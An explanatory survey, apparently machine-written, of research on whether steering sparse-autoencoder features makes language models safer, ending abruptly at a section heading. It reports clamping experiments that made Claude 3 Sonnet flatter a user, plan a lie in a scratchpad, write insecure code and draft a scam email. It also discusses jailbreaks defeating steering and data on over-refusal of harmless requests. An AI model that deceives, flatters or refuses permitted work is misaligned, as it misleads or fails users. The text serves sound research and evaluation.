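# Can interpretable features make AI models safer? Tests that intervene on safety-relevant features

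## Features, interventions and the claim that remained to be shown

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model between its input and its output. Large language models are hard to study this way because engineers don't write their rules. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts text well, and those numbers come without an explanation. Some interpretability research looks for *features*, which are directions inside a model that correspond to concepts a person can name, such as a city, a bug in a program or flattery. Some of these concepts matter for safety. A company that could locate deception or dangerous knowledge inside its model might be able to monitor or reduce it.

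*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), from the AI company Anthropic, reported many such features in a commercial model and showed that changing them changed the model's answers. Templeton and colleagues added that they had not shown any benefit for safety. Other researchers have since tried to find out whether there is one. To follow their experiments, it helps to know what a feature is, how researchers extract it and what they do when they change it.

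### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. The list at one layer for one token is an *activation*. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back in. An activation halfway up the stack is therefore a running sum of what the earlier layers contributed, called the *residual stream*. The model computes its prediction of the next token from the end of the stream, so a change made halfway can affect everything computed after it.

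An activation can also be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number in the list. A list of two numbers would be an arrow on a sheet of paper, but real activations have far more numbers. Much of the research assumes that models represent concepts as directions in this space, and that more of a concept means a longer step along its direction. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trace the idea in *Toy Models of Superposition* to a well-known result about the lists of numbers that stand for words. Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a list close to the one for "queen".

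### Why single neurons seemed to mix concepts

A concept often does not seem to have its own neuron, a single unit whose output is one of the numbers in a layer. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A researcher who sees that neuron switch on learns little about what the model is processing.

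The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. Elhage and colleagues showed this effect by training a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network stored only the two most important ones, at right angles. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, in two opposite pairs. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

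Packing features this way makes them interfere with one another. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature present at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31, the cosine of 72 degrees, on each neighbour. This interference does little harm if the features rarely occur together. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that rare features are natural candidates for superposition, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions.

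Mixed neurons can also arise without superposition. Bricken and colleagues describe a single on-off neuron and four equally likely contexts, each followed by a different next token. If the neuron fires in only one context, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires in two, the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.7. Because training reduces loss, it produces a mixed neuron even though nothing is in superposition. In 2023 and 2024 these arguments led many researchers to look for a better unit than the neuron, though later comparisons have raised doubts about how much neurons need unmixing.

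### The sparse autoencoder

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features out of a large dictionary. It has two parts. The encoder takes an activation **x** and computes a strength for each of the *F* features in the dictionary:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

Here **w**ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are numbers that the SAE learns, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation by adding up the features' directions **d**ᵢ, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant **b**:

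$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Training minimises the average, over many activations, of a loss with two terms:

$$L = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\lVert \mathbf{d}_i \rVert$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises the total strength of the active features, which pushes most of them to zero on any given token. The second term includes the length of **d**ᵢ because training could otherwise lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by making every strength tiny and every direction long. After training, researchers usually rescale each direction to length 1 and adjust the strengths to compensate.

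The reconstruction is never perfect, and the reconstruction error, **e** = **x** − **x̂**, contains whatever the dictionary failed to capture. λ sets the balance between accuracy and sparsity, and no theory gives its right value. Templeton and colleagues concede that the whole loss is only a stand-in for their actual goal of finding features that people can interpret.

The main attraction of SAEs is that researchers don't have to specify in advance which concepts to find. A *probe*, a simple classifier trained on labelled activations, can only find the property that its labels describe, whereas an SAE may find concepts that no one thought to look for.

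The drawback is that the features come without labels. To label one, researchers collect the texts on which it is strongest and look for what those texts share. With millions of features, they leave most of this work to another language model, which reads the examples and writes a short description. Templeton and colleagues checked four features with simple meanings by having Claude 3 Opus grade how well the description fitted the text in about 1,000 cases of each, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (cleanly identifies the text). The descriptions fitted well when the feature responded strongly, but less well when it responded weakly. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, for instance, also responded weakly to other San Francisco landmarks.

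*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of reader's notes on the study, objects that such names give a false sense of security, because most of the time the bridge feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. The opposite failure, in which the text is about the concept but the feature stays at zero, matters a good deal to anyone who hopes to use a feature as an alarm. It was harder to measure, and Templeton and colleagues largely left it to later work.

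SAE output is also long, even when the features are labeled. An SAE processes one token at a time, so even a brief transcript can yield thousands to millions of feature values, many of them about syntax. In June 2026, Anthropic still described studying transcripts this way as "unwieldy".

### Steering, clamping and ablation

Researchers can see what a feature responds to by observing when it activates, but to learn what it does, they change it while the model runs. They do this in one of three ways: *steering* adds a multiple of a direction to the activations, *clamping* holds a feature at a chosen value, and *ablation* sets a feature to zero or removes its direction from the activations.

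Suppose an activation has only two numbers, **x** = (3, 2), and a feature has direction **d** = (0.6, 0.8). Suppose also that the encoder gives the feature a strength *f* of 2, and the highest strength observed for it is 4.

| Intervention | Formula | Setting | New activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | **x** + α**d** | α = 5 | (6, 6) |
| Clamping | **x** + (*c* − *f*)**d** | *c* = 20, five times the maximum | (13.8, 16.4) |
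| Ablation of the feature | **x** − *f***d** | strength goes from 2 to 0 | (1.8, 0.4) |
| Ablation of the direction | **x** − (**x**·**d**)**d** | **x**·**d** = 3.4 | (0.96, −0.72) |

Steering moves every activation by the same amount, whatever the text, while clamping moves each one by the amount needed to bring the feature to the chosen value. The two kinds of ablation give different results because other features, the constant and the reconstruction error can all have a component along **d**. The encoder gives this feature a strength of 2, but the activation's component along **d** is 3.4, and only the operation in the last row of the table removes all of it.

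The clamping formula follows from how Templeton and colleagues ran their experiments. At every token, they split the activation into the SAE's reconstruction and the error, changed one feature in the reconstruction, and added the error back unchanged. They found that interesting effects usually required values well outside a feature's normal range, perhaps because related features that would normally be active alongside it were left unchanged. Most of their experiments used values between −10 and 10 times a feature's observed maximum. At around 100 times the maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly.

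Templeton and colleagues used ablation for a different purpose, to find out which features an answer depended on. Given "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", the model correctly continues with "Sacramento". They set each active feature to zero in turn and measured how much this weakened the answer. Features for Kobe Bryant, California and the Los Angeles Lakers were among the five with the largest effect, yet the Lakers feature was the 70th most active on the prompt. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effect. A feature's activation strength is therefore a poor guide to how much the model's answer depends on it.

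### The Claude 3 Sonnet study

Before 2024, researchers had mostly tried SAEs on small models, and it was unclear whether they would work on large ones. Templeton and colleagues applied them to Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized model, then in commercial use. They trained three SAEs on the residual stream at the middle layer, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. In the largest SAE, about 65 per cent of the features were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, which left about 12 million live features.

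The features seemed to be more than relabelled neurons. In a random sample from the smallest dictionary, 82 per cent of features had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in any earlier layer. Randomly chosen features were also easier to interpret, on average, than randomly chosen neurons.

The researchers could not read through millions of features, so they searched for the ones relevant to safety. Their main method was to give the model a prompt about a concept and see which features responded most. Many of these features responded to punctuation or particular words, so the researchers often used sets of prompts and kept only the features that were active on all the relevant prompts and inactive on contrasting ones. For insecure code, they trained a simple classifier on the feature values of secure and vulnerable programs and looked for the features that separated the two. They also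 looked at the neighbours of features they had already found, and estimated which features contributed most to a particular answer. When the model refused to explain how to make methamphetamine, this last method identified a general feature for harmful content as a contributor to the word "cannot" in its reply.

The searches produced features for many concepts, including backdoors in code, biological weapons, manipulation, hatred, and "biding time" while hiding one's strength, and the researchers then clamped some of them. When they set the unsafe-code feature to 5 times its maximum, the model wrote a short C program that reserved one byte too few for a piece of text, a classic security flaw called a buffer overflow, and failed to release the memory afterwards. The unmodified model wrote the program correctly. When they set the feature for sycophantic praise to 5 times its maximum, the model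 praised a user who claimed to have invented the phrase "Stop and smell the roses" as an unmatched genius. Normally it points out that the saying is old. A secrecy feature at the same setting led the model to plan a lie to the user in a scratchpad, where it reasons before answering. A scam-email feature at 10 times its maximum led it to draft a request for a million dollars that it would otherwise have refused to write.

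Axios noted in *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain* (2024) that people with bad intentions could adjust the same features to increase a model's capacity for harm. Anthropic responded in its summary of the study that ordinary users cannot adjust these features, and that people with access to a model's internal numbers already have much simpler ways to remove its safeguards.

A few interventions improved the model's behavior. Templeton and colleagues asked the model to forget a word, which a transformer cannot do while the word is still in its input. By default, the model answered that it had forgotten the word. A feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before this answer. When the researchers clamped that feature to twice its maximum activation, the model gave the word and answered that it could not forget it. Clamping a feature for openness and honesty also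 produced an accurate answer. In another test, they clamped a feature for code errors to −5 times its maximum, and the model rewrote a faulty program without the error, although this result depended on small details of the prompt.

For 24 hours, Anthropic let the public try one of the interventions, a version of the model with the bridge feature turned up, which it described in *Golden Gate Claude*. When asked how to spend ten dollars, this version recommended driving across the Golden Gate Bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it told one about a car that longed to cross the bridge.

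Templeton and colleagues were more careful about safety than their demonstrations might suggest. They warned against reading much into the existence of a deception feature, since knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. They wrote that their work "does not show that any features are actually useful for safety", only that many seem plausibly useful. Anthropic's summary named monitoring, reducing bias and removing dangerous subject matter as possible uses, but listed showing that the features "can actually be used to improve safety" as work still to do.

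### Why making a model worse is weak evidence

Most of these demonstrations pushed the model into a fault that it does not normally show. The researchers had chosen the feature labels by looking at what the features respond to, and the demonstrations showed that the labels also predict, at least roughly, what the features do. But making a model better is harder, and success at inducing faults is little evidence that intervening on features can do it.

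It is easier for an intervention to make a program insecure than to make it secure, because a single flaw in any line makes the whole program insecure.

Increasing a feature's activation also shows only that the feature *can* produce a behaviour, which may normally arise in some other way. For example, a model might write insecure code because it never learned the safe method, while its unsafe-code feature stays at zero. Ablating the feature would then change nothing. Several features may also represent the same concept. One San Francisco feature in the smallest of the three dictionaries corresponded to eleven narrower ones in the largest, and Templeton and colleagues suspected that many separate features represent errors in code. If deception is similar, turning off one feature may leave the others active.

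Some of the relevant features may not be in the dictionary. Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 per cent of London boroughs, although the model could list them all. They estimate that a dictionary would need around a billion working features to include one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. Rare and dangerous topics could well lack features for this reason.

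Interventions can also have side effects. Golden Gate Claude mentioned the bridge in answers where it was irrelevant. This made the demonstration appealing, but in a safety measure it would be an *off-target effect*, a change in behaviour that the intervention was not meant to cause. The honesty example is the most encouraging of the set, but it covers only one prompt, the same one the researchers used to pick out the internal-conflict feature. It doesn't show how the same clamping affects the model's other answers. A plain instruction to be accurate might have worked just as well.

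Casper (2024), in *EIS XIII*, made this last kind of objection on the day the study appeared. He had listed beforehand ten things the study might accomplish, with a probability for each, and judged that it had accomplished three, about as many as his probabilities had led him to expect. He thought the study was a proof of concept for a useful kind of task, but that it had not found and removed a harmful behaviour in a way that could compete with existing methods. He also called its examples cherry-picked. In the comments below the post, he suggested a better experiment, which would fix a list of changes in advance, try to make them with an SAE, and compare the results with a *baseline*, meaning a simpler method such as fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples). One commenter replied that learning whether the method worked on large models was important in itself, and that independent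 researchers could not have run that test. That seems right, but it defends the study's scientific value and does not settle whether the method can make models safer.

Templeton and colleagues had made an informal comparison using seven cases in which clamping a feature had worked. For each case, they built another steering direction from one or two pairs of example texts, by subtracting the average activation on the contrasting texts from the average on the relevant ones. Steering with this direction worked about as well as clamping the feature in two cases and failed to give useful results in five. The comparison favoured features because it included only cases where they had already worked and gave the other method very few examples. Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that the other method might do as well as features or better with more examples.

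## What a test must show before a feature counts as improving safety

Calling a feature "useful for safety" makes several claims at once, and an experiment can support one without settling the others. A feature for deception might respond to deceptive text without influencing what the model writes. Changing it might influence the model's answers but also make them worse in other ways. Or changing it might work well, but no better than adding a sentence to the prompt. The table below orders these claims from weakest to strongest. Over-refusal, in the fourth row, means refusing harmless requests.

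| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The feature is active when the concept is present | Feature values on labelled text, including text without the concept |
| Changing the feature changes behaviour | An intervention, and an equally large change to random features for comparison |
| The change lowers a harm that matters | A measure of the harm itself, not just of a related word or score |
| The cost is acceptable | Tests of ability and of over-refusal |
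| It beats the best simpler method | A prompt, probe or fine-tuned model that researchers tuned with equal care |
| It holds on new inputs and under pressure | Prompts that played no part in choosing the feature, and attempts to defeat it |

Much of the lower half of the table matches the criteria that Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) propose for interpretability research in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*. They criticize researchers for comparing interpretability methods mainly with one another, which they call "grading on a curve". They think a useful method should beat prompting and fine-tuning, work across models and settings, and leave unrelated abilities intact. They don't demand this of every study, since exploratory work may prove useful later.

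*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal to separate three questions. The first is whether certain activations occur together with refusal. The second is whether changing them changes how often the model refuses. The third is whether a given change would have made the model refuse a particular harmful prompt that it answered. Evidence on one question doesn't settle the next. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. That count depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", and they attribute the mismatch to the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than to unreliable findings.

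### Why no claim implies the next

A feature can track a concept closely and still have no effect on the model's answer. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B on 400 patient cases, 144 of which doctors had judged hazardous. The model flagged only 65 of the 144. Yet a probe on its activations separated hazardous from benign cases with a score of 0.98, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The researchers then trained an SAE and found 3,695 features that correlated with hazards. Clamping the top 20 to their average values in cases the model got right corrected none of the 79 missed hazards, and doubling those values made no difference.

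The quality of the SAE may partly explain why these features did not work. Basu and colleagues trained it on activations from the same 400 cases, a tiny amount of text, and an average of 1,455 of its features were active on each token, compared with fewer than 300 in Templeton and colleagues' SAEs. A better SAE might have contained features that worked, but the thousands of significant correlations gave no indication that these features would fail.

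An intervention can change a model's behaviour without reducing harm. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* compares the effects of steering meant to reduce social stereotypes in pretrained and fine-tuned models. Steering suppressed stereotypical outputs in the pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in the fine-tuned ones. This difference was not visible in the aggregate score. Refusal rates have a similar weakness, because a refusal prevents harm only if the answer would have helped someone do harm.

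An intervention that reduces harmful answers can also make a model refuse too many harmless requests. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes steering the model Qwen3-4B with a refusal feature. On XSTest, a set of harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them, refusals of the harmful requests rose from 69 to 95 per cent, while refusals of the harmless ones rose from 3 to 52 per cent. The rise in both suggests that the intervention strengthened a general tendency to refuse, which a test with only harmful requests would not have shown.

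Even if the side effects had been small, the feature might still be unnecessary if a line in the system prompt did the same job, since a prompt needs no access to activations and anyone can read it. This comparison is informative only if the simpler method is tested fairly, which Templeton and colleagues did not do in their informal comparison. The layer at which each method acts can also change the result. In *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) found that on one model an apparent advantage for SAE features reversed once ordinary steering acted at the same layer.

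Finally, a method can outperform others on ordinary prompts but lose that advantage when users phrase requests differently or try to restore a suppressed behaviour. Goyal and Daumé's experiments, described below, show how large this loss can be.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Ablation removes a feature to test whether a behaviour needs it, and steering adds the feature to test whether it is enough to cause the behaviour. *From Approximation to Emergence* limits both conclusions to the conditions of the test. If the behaviour disappears under ablation, this suggests that the feature is necessary for a particular range of inputs. If steering produces the behaviour, this suggests that the feature is sufficient in a particular context.

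Whether a feature must be necessary or sufficient for a behavior depends on the safety measure. A developer who hopes to prevent deception by ablating a feature needs that feature to be necessary, since otherwise the model can deceive without it. To make a model refuse by steering, a developer only needs a feature that is sufficient to cause refusal. Whether the model normally uses that feature to refuse is then more a scientific question than a practical one, at least until the intervention is used on untested inputs.

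*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) gives a small example in which parts of a circuit are necessary for a behaviour but not sufficient on their own. Activation patching means copying activations from one run of a model into another. The circuit responds to the words "Nobel" and "Peace", and an early component in it passes information to a later neuron. Corrupting the word representations, the early component or the neuron breaks the behaviour, so all of them are necessary. When the whole input is corrupted, restoring the neuron brings the behaviour back, but restoring any other part alone does not.

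Larger models show the same split. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) examines directions that affect whether a model declines to answer when it lacks the knowledge. In a Llama model, installing the direction was nearly enough to make the model decline, but removing it at the token naming the subject barely reduced declining. A Gemma model showed the opposite pattern.

If ablating a feature doesn't change a model's behaviour, that is only weak evidence that the feature doesn't matter. In a preliminary check for *Many Are My Names* (2026), ablating a single SAE feature rarely changed the behaviour the researchers already knew it was tied to. One reason they give is that a model attends to the same information at several tokens, so it can recover from one token what was removed at another.

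*Refit the Probe* (2026) proposes a more thorough ablation. The experimenter fits a probe, removes its direction from the activations, fits a new probe to what remains, and repeats this until no linear probe does better than chance. The experimenter then ablates all the collected directions together and compares the damage with that from ablating a random set of the same size, which is a fairer test of necessity. On a parity task, 23 directions had to be removed before a new probe's accuracy fell to 51.4 per cent (chance is 50). The model still solved the task, so it didn't need the information at that layer, even though it had been easy to read there.

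A test's result also depends on the value that replaces the feature's activation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary choice for a model component, since the component may never output zero in normal use, and that researchers often substitute its average output instead. This problem is probably milder for SAE features, because most of them are at zero on most text.

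Successful steering with a very large vector is little evidence of how the model normally produces a behaviour. According to *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, the published steering it re-examines added a vector about twice as long as the activation itself. A vector that large can act through parts of the model that the feature never affects at its natural strength.

A direction that can cause a behaviour may not be able to suppress it. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) tested steering only in cases where the unwanted behaviour was absent, so it could measure only how well steering induced the behaviour. A safety measure would have to remove the behaviour where it is present, and the paper leaves that test to future work.

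Joshi and colleagues set a stricter standard for necessity than most ablation studies meet. They treat necessity as the claim that, on a specific input, the model's answer would have been different without the component. To establish this, a researcher has to state what else stays fixed while the component changes. An average effect over many prompts doesn't establish it. The average may be enough for a developer choosing a safety measure, but not for an investigator who wants to know why a model did something harmful on one occasion.

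### The controls

Any large enough disturbance to a model's activations will change its answers. A control that intervenes on random features shows how much of an effect comes from the disturbance alone. Basu and colleagues also tested Steerling-8B, a model that routes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts. When they suppressed the concepts most closely tied to each type of hazard, the model caught 17 of 85 emergencies that it had previously missed. When they suppressed random concepts, it caught 26. In both cases, the model also lost more than half of its 47 correct detections. Without the random control, readers might have mistaken the 17 corrections for a modest benefit of suppressing the hazard-related concepts.

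A random control must change the model's activations as much as the real intervention does, and using the same number of features doesn't guarantee this. Luo and colleagues ablated 1,600 refusal-related features in Gemma-2-27B and, as a control, 1,600 random ones. The control was far too weak, because ablating the refusal-related features changed the activations by about 28 per cent of their size, while ablating the random ones changed them by only 2 per cent. Most of the random features were presumably inactive on those prompts, so setting them to zero did very little.

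One random direction is also too few. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) examines an intervention that made a model produce strange placeholder codes. With five random directions, none of 240 outputs contained such codes, but the true rate could still have been as high as 1.6 per cent. With 50 directions, 6 of 2,400 outputs contained them, and the upper limit on the true rate fell to 0.54 per cent.

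The two interventions should also act at the same layers and tokens, because a push at one layer is a different treatment from a push of the same total size spread over forty layers.

It helps to include inputs on which the intervention should not change the model's behavior. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) describes such a test for grammar. Ablating features for grammatical errors should change the model's preferences on ungrammatical sentences more than ablating an equal number of random features does, and should change almost nothing on grammatical sentences. A safety test can use the same design, with harmful and harmless requests in place of ungrammatical and grammatical sentences.

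Researchers should choose the feature and its strength on one set of prompts and measure the result on another, the *held-out* prompts. The Qwen3 refusal experiment did this for the feature but not for the strength. It used a single example, a refused request about hacking, to find the feature, and tested it on three datasets. Refusals of harmful requests rose by 27 percentage points on XSTest but by only 14 on WildGuard. However, the researchers chose the range of steering strengths after plotting refusal rates on those same datasets, so the reported gains are probably somewhat too high.

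The model's output must also still make sense. When Luo and colleagues ablated 3,200 features in a smaller Gemma model, only 31 per cent of its replies passed an automatic coherence check. A person read 30 replies that had failed this check and that a safety classifier had marked unsafe. All 30 were degenerate text rather than real help with a harmful request. The Qwen3 experiment had no coherence check, and it counted a reply as a refusal if it contained one of twelve phrases such as "I cannot". Steering with a random feature cut refusals of harmful requests from 69 per cent to 2 per cent. The model might have complied, or it might have written nonsense, which rarely contains such phrases. Comparing the 95 per cent refusal rate under the refusal feature with this 2 per cent also greatly overstates how much the feature raised refusals above the unmodified model's 69 per cent.

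One automated judge isn't enough, because judges make mistakes and an intervention may produce exactly the kind of text they misclassify. After one SAE ablation in Gemma-2-2B, a safety classifier rated 48 per cent of the replies as coherent and harmful. A second classifier, which checks whether the reply actually carries out the harmful request, put the figure at 1 per cent for the same replies. Simple keyword rules can err just as badly. Basu and colleagues' rules missed advice phrased in the third person, such as a suggestion to contact the patient's doctor. Better rules raised Qwen's measured hazard detection rate before any intervention from 45 to 73 per cent.

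Tests of ability need the same variety. Luo and colleagues found that ablating 1,600 random features in Gemma-2-9B lowered its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, only from 69 to 68 per cent, but lowered its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 70 to 38 per cent.

### Goyal and Daumé's study of over-refusal

Safety training tends to make models overcautious. A model that refuses to explain how to build a bomb may also refuse to explain how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, used steering to reduce such over-refusal and then looked for changes they did not want. They call the absence of unwanted changes *specificity* and distinguish three kinds:

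- *General specificity*: the model stays fluent and keeps its unrelated abilities.
- *Control specificity*: it keeps closely related behaviour that ought to stay the same, in this case refusing harmful requests.
- *Robust specificity*: it keeps that related behaviour when the inputs change, for instance when a user adds a *jailbreak*, a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards.

Of the twelve earlier steering methods and benchmarks reviewed, two included a test of control specificity and none included a test of robust specificity.

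Goyal and Daumé tested five steering methods on four open models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. The simplest method steers with the difference between the average activations on helpful answers and on refusals, much as Templeton and colleagues did in their comparison. Goyal and Daumé left out SAE features because earlier comparisons had found SAEs weaker and often unable to isolate refusal. They chose each steering strength on separate validation prompts to best balance answering harmless requests and refusing harmful ones. For the jailbreak test, they put each of 25 jailbreak prompts in front of each of 100 harmful requests, for a total of 2,500 attempts. A classifier judged whether the replies were safe.

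The simplest method gave these results, in per cent before and after steering:

| Model | Answers harmless requests | MMLU score | Safe on plain harmful requests | Safe under jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 84 → 92 | 55 → 48 | 97 → 93 | 55 → 27 |
| Qwen 7B | 84 → 94 | 62 → 59 | 88 → 86 | 60 → 44 |
| Llama 3B | 68 → 100 | 49 → 50 | 95 → 87 | 92 → 77 |
| Gemma 2B | 63 → 81 | 29 → 29 | 92 → 96 | 60 → 44 |

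The other methods had similar results. Safety under jailbreaks fell by between 5 and 30 points in all twenty combinations of model and method. The usual checks would have caught little of this. Changes in ability were not statistically significant, except for one method that cut Qwen's MMLU score by 29 points, and safety on plain harmful requests never fell by more than 10 points. A developer who ran only these checks could have released the steered Llama 8B without knowing that it had lost half its resistance to jailbreaks.

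Adding examples of properly refused harmful requests to the data used to find the direction did little to preserve refusals. Goyal and Daumé ran versions with and without these examples, and for the simplest method on Llama 8B, safety under jailbreaks fell by 28 points in both.

Their explanation is based on a two-dimensional plot of the activations, in which harmful requests preceded by a jailbreak lay much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful requests did. If a jailbreak works by making a harmful request look harmless to the model, then steering that makes the model more likely to answer harmless-looking requests will also make it more likely to answer jailbroken ones. This is plausible, but a two-dimensional plot leaves out most of what distinguishes the activations, and they did not test the explanation by intervening.

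A second experiment suggests that the problem isn't limited to refusal. The intervention was meant to make models rely on a supplied passage when it contradicted what they had learned in training. On Llama 8B, the simplest method raised the share of answers that followed the passage from 35 to 52 per cent. Accuracy hardly changed when there was no passage, but it fell from 46 to 25 per cent when the passage was on a related but irrelevant subject, such as the winner of the same championship in a different year.

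These results concern small models and directions that come from labelled examples, so they don't show that an SAE feature would fail in the same way. The main experiment also steered towards compliance, and steering towards refusal might not weaken a model against jailbreaks. Still, the loss isn't limited to steering that targets refusal. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) reports that even steering a model towards shorter answers made attacks on it succeed more often. It also reports that correcting the steering vector along a single direction removed the added risk, often left the model safer than it had been without steering, and preserved the intended effect. If this correction also works against new kinds of attack, developers can repair the loss of robustness, but they have to test for it first.

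### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Researchers find a refusal feature in a model and steer with it. They test the model on 500 harmful requests, 500 harmless requests that sound alarming, and an ability benchmark.

| Condition | Refuses harmful | Refuses harmless | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 70% | 4% | 65% |
| Feature steering | 90% | 24% | 62% |
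| Random features, equal strength (average of 50) | 76% | 9% | 63% |
| Safety prompt | 88% | 7% | 65% |
| Weaker feature steering | 79% | 7% | 65% |

In the first column, steering raises refusals of harmful requests from 70 to 90 per cent, and harmful answers fall from 150 to 50. From this column alone, the researchers might reasonably say that the feature makes the model safer.

The random features raise refusals to 76 per cent, so disturbing the activations accounts for about 6 of the 20 points, perhaps because a disrupted model refuses more readily. The remaining 14 points seem to depend on this particular feature. The researchers can still say that the feature influences refusal, but they should report its specific effect as 14 points.

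Over-refusal matters more. Refusals of harmless requests rise from 4 to 24 per cent, the same 20-point increase as for harmful ones. Steering makes the model refuse more requests of both kinds, with no sign that it distinguishes them any better. How bad this is depends on who uses the model. If 50 of every 1,000 alarming-sounding requests are harmful, steering makes the model refuse 10 more harmful requests and 190 more harmless ones.

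Steering the model lowers its benchmark score by 3 points. Steering random features lowers the score by 2 points, so most of the loss probably comes from the strength of the steering. This suggests trying weaker steering.

Next the researchers write a prompt that tells the model to refuse dangerous requests and to answer harmless ones that sound dangerous. With the prompt, the model refuses 88 per cent of harmful requests. The 2-point gap between the prompt and steering is about one standard error with 500 requests, too small to show that either works better. The prompt raises over-refusal by only 3 points and does not change the benchmark score. Among the same 1,000 requests, the model with the prompt stops 9 more harmful answers than it does without it, and refuses about 29 more harmless requests. When the researchers weaken the steering until its over-refusal matches the prompt's, the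 model refuses only 79 per cent of harmful requests. With over-refusal equal, the prompt is clearly better, so there is no longer a case for using the feature.

A test with jailbreaks could still show that the feature is useful. Suppose the researchers add jailbreaks before the harmful requests, and the unmodified model refuses 40 per cent of them, the prompted model 44 per cent and the weakly steered model 58 per cent. Steering would then resist jailbreaks better than the prompt does, because the change to the activations stays in place even when a jailbreak tells the model to ignore its instructions. The natural next step would be to combine steering with the prompt, measure over-refusal again, and try jailbreaks that none of the researchers had seen when they chose the steering strength.

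## Experiments that change features while the model runs

After the Claude 3 Sonnet study, several groups tested whether changing features could reduce social bias, jailbreaks or hazardous knowledge across hundreds or thousands of test questions, rather than on one chosen prompt. The first attempts, in late 2024, changed the targeted behaviour but often made the model worse in other ways. Later attempts did less damage, mainly because researchers chose the features differently or intervened on only some prompts.

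### Social bias in Claude 3 Sonnet

The earliest of these tests, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), covered 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet that respond to text about social bias or political ideology. The researchers steered with each feature at nine strengths, called steering factors, between −20 and 20. They measured the model's ability with MMLU and with PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research. They measured bias with BBQ, which scores nine kinds of social bias, and added multiple-choice questions about abortion and immigration.

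Steering any of the 29 features between −5 and 5 did little harm to the model's ability. Outside that range, scores fell sharply.

Two features lowered bias within the usable range. Steering with a "multiple perspectives and balance" feature at a factor of 5 cut the overall bias score by about 3 per cent and left accuracy on the benchmark unchanged. Bias fell more for age (17 per cent) and disability (7 per cent). A "neutrality and impartiality" feature had a similar effect but slightly reduced accuracy. Both features tended to lower bias on all nine dimensions, so the effect is unlikely to be due to chance. But the researchers noticed these two among the results for 29 features and did not test them on a second bias benchmark. It is unclear whether they would make the model fairer in ordinary conversation.

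Other features had effects that would be hard to guess from their labels, which describe only the text that activates a feature. Changing a "gender bias awareness" feature from −5 to 5 raised the gender bias score by 10 per cent. It also raised age bias by 13 per cent, although the feature does not necessarily respond to text about age.

Steering also had unexpected effects on answers to political questions. A feature for anti-abortion views increased anti-abortion answers by 50 per cent, as expected. But it also increased anti-immigration answers by about 22 per cent, while a feature for immigration increased them by only 4 per cent. A developer who steered with the first feature and checked only the abortion questions would have missed the large effect on immigration answers.

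A result that looks good can be hard to interpret. Changing a "political neutrality" feature raised the share of anti-abortion answers from 32 to 50 per cent. Anthropic took this as a sign of neutrality, but a model that picked between two answers at random would also give anti-abortion answers about 50 per cent of the time.

In a small comparison on the same political topics, prompts turned out to be about as selective as feature steering.

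### Refusal in Phi-3 Mini

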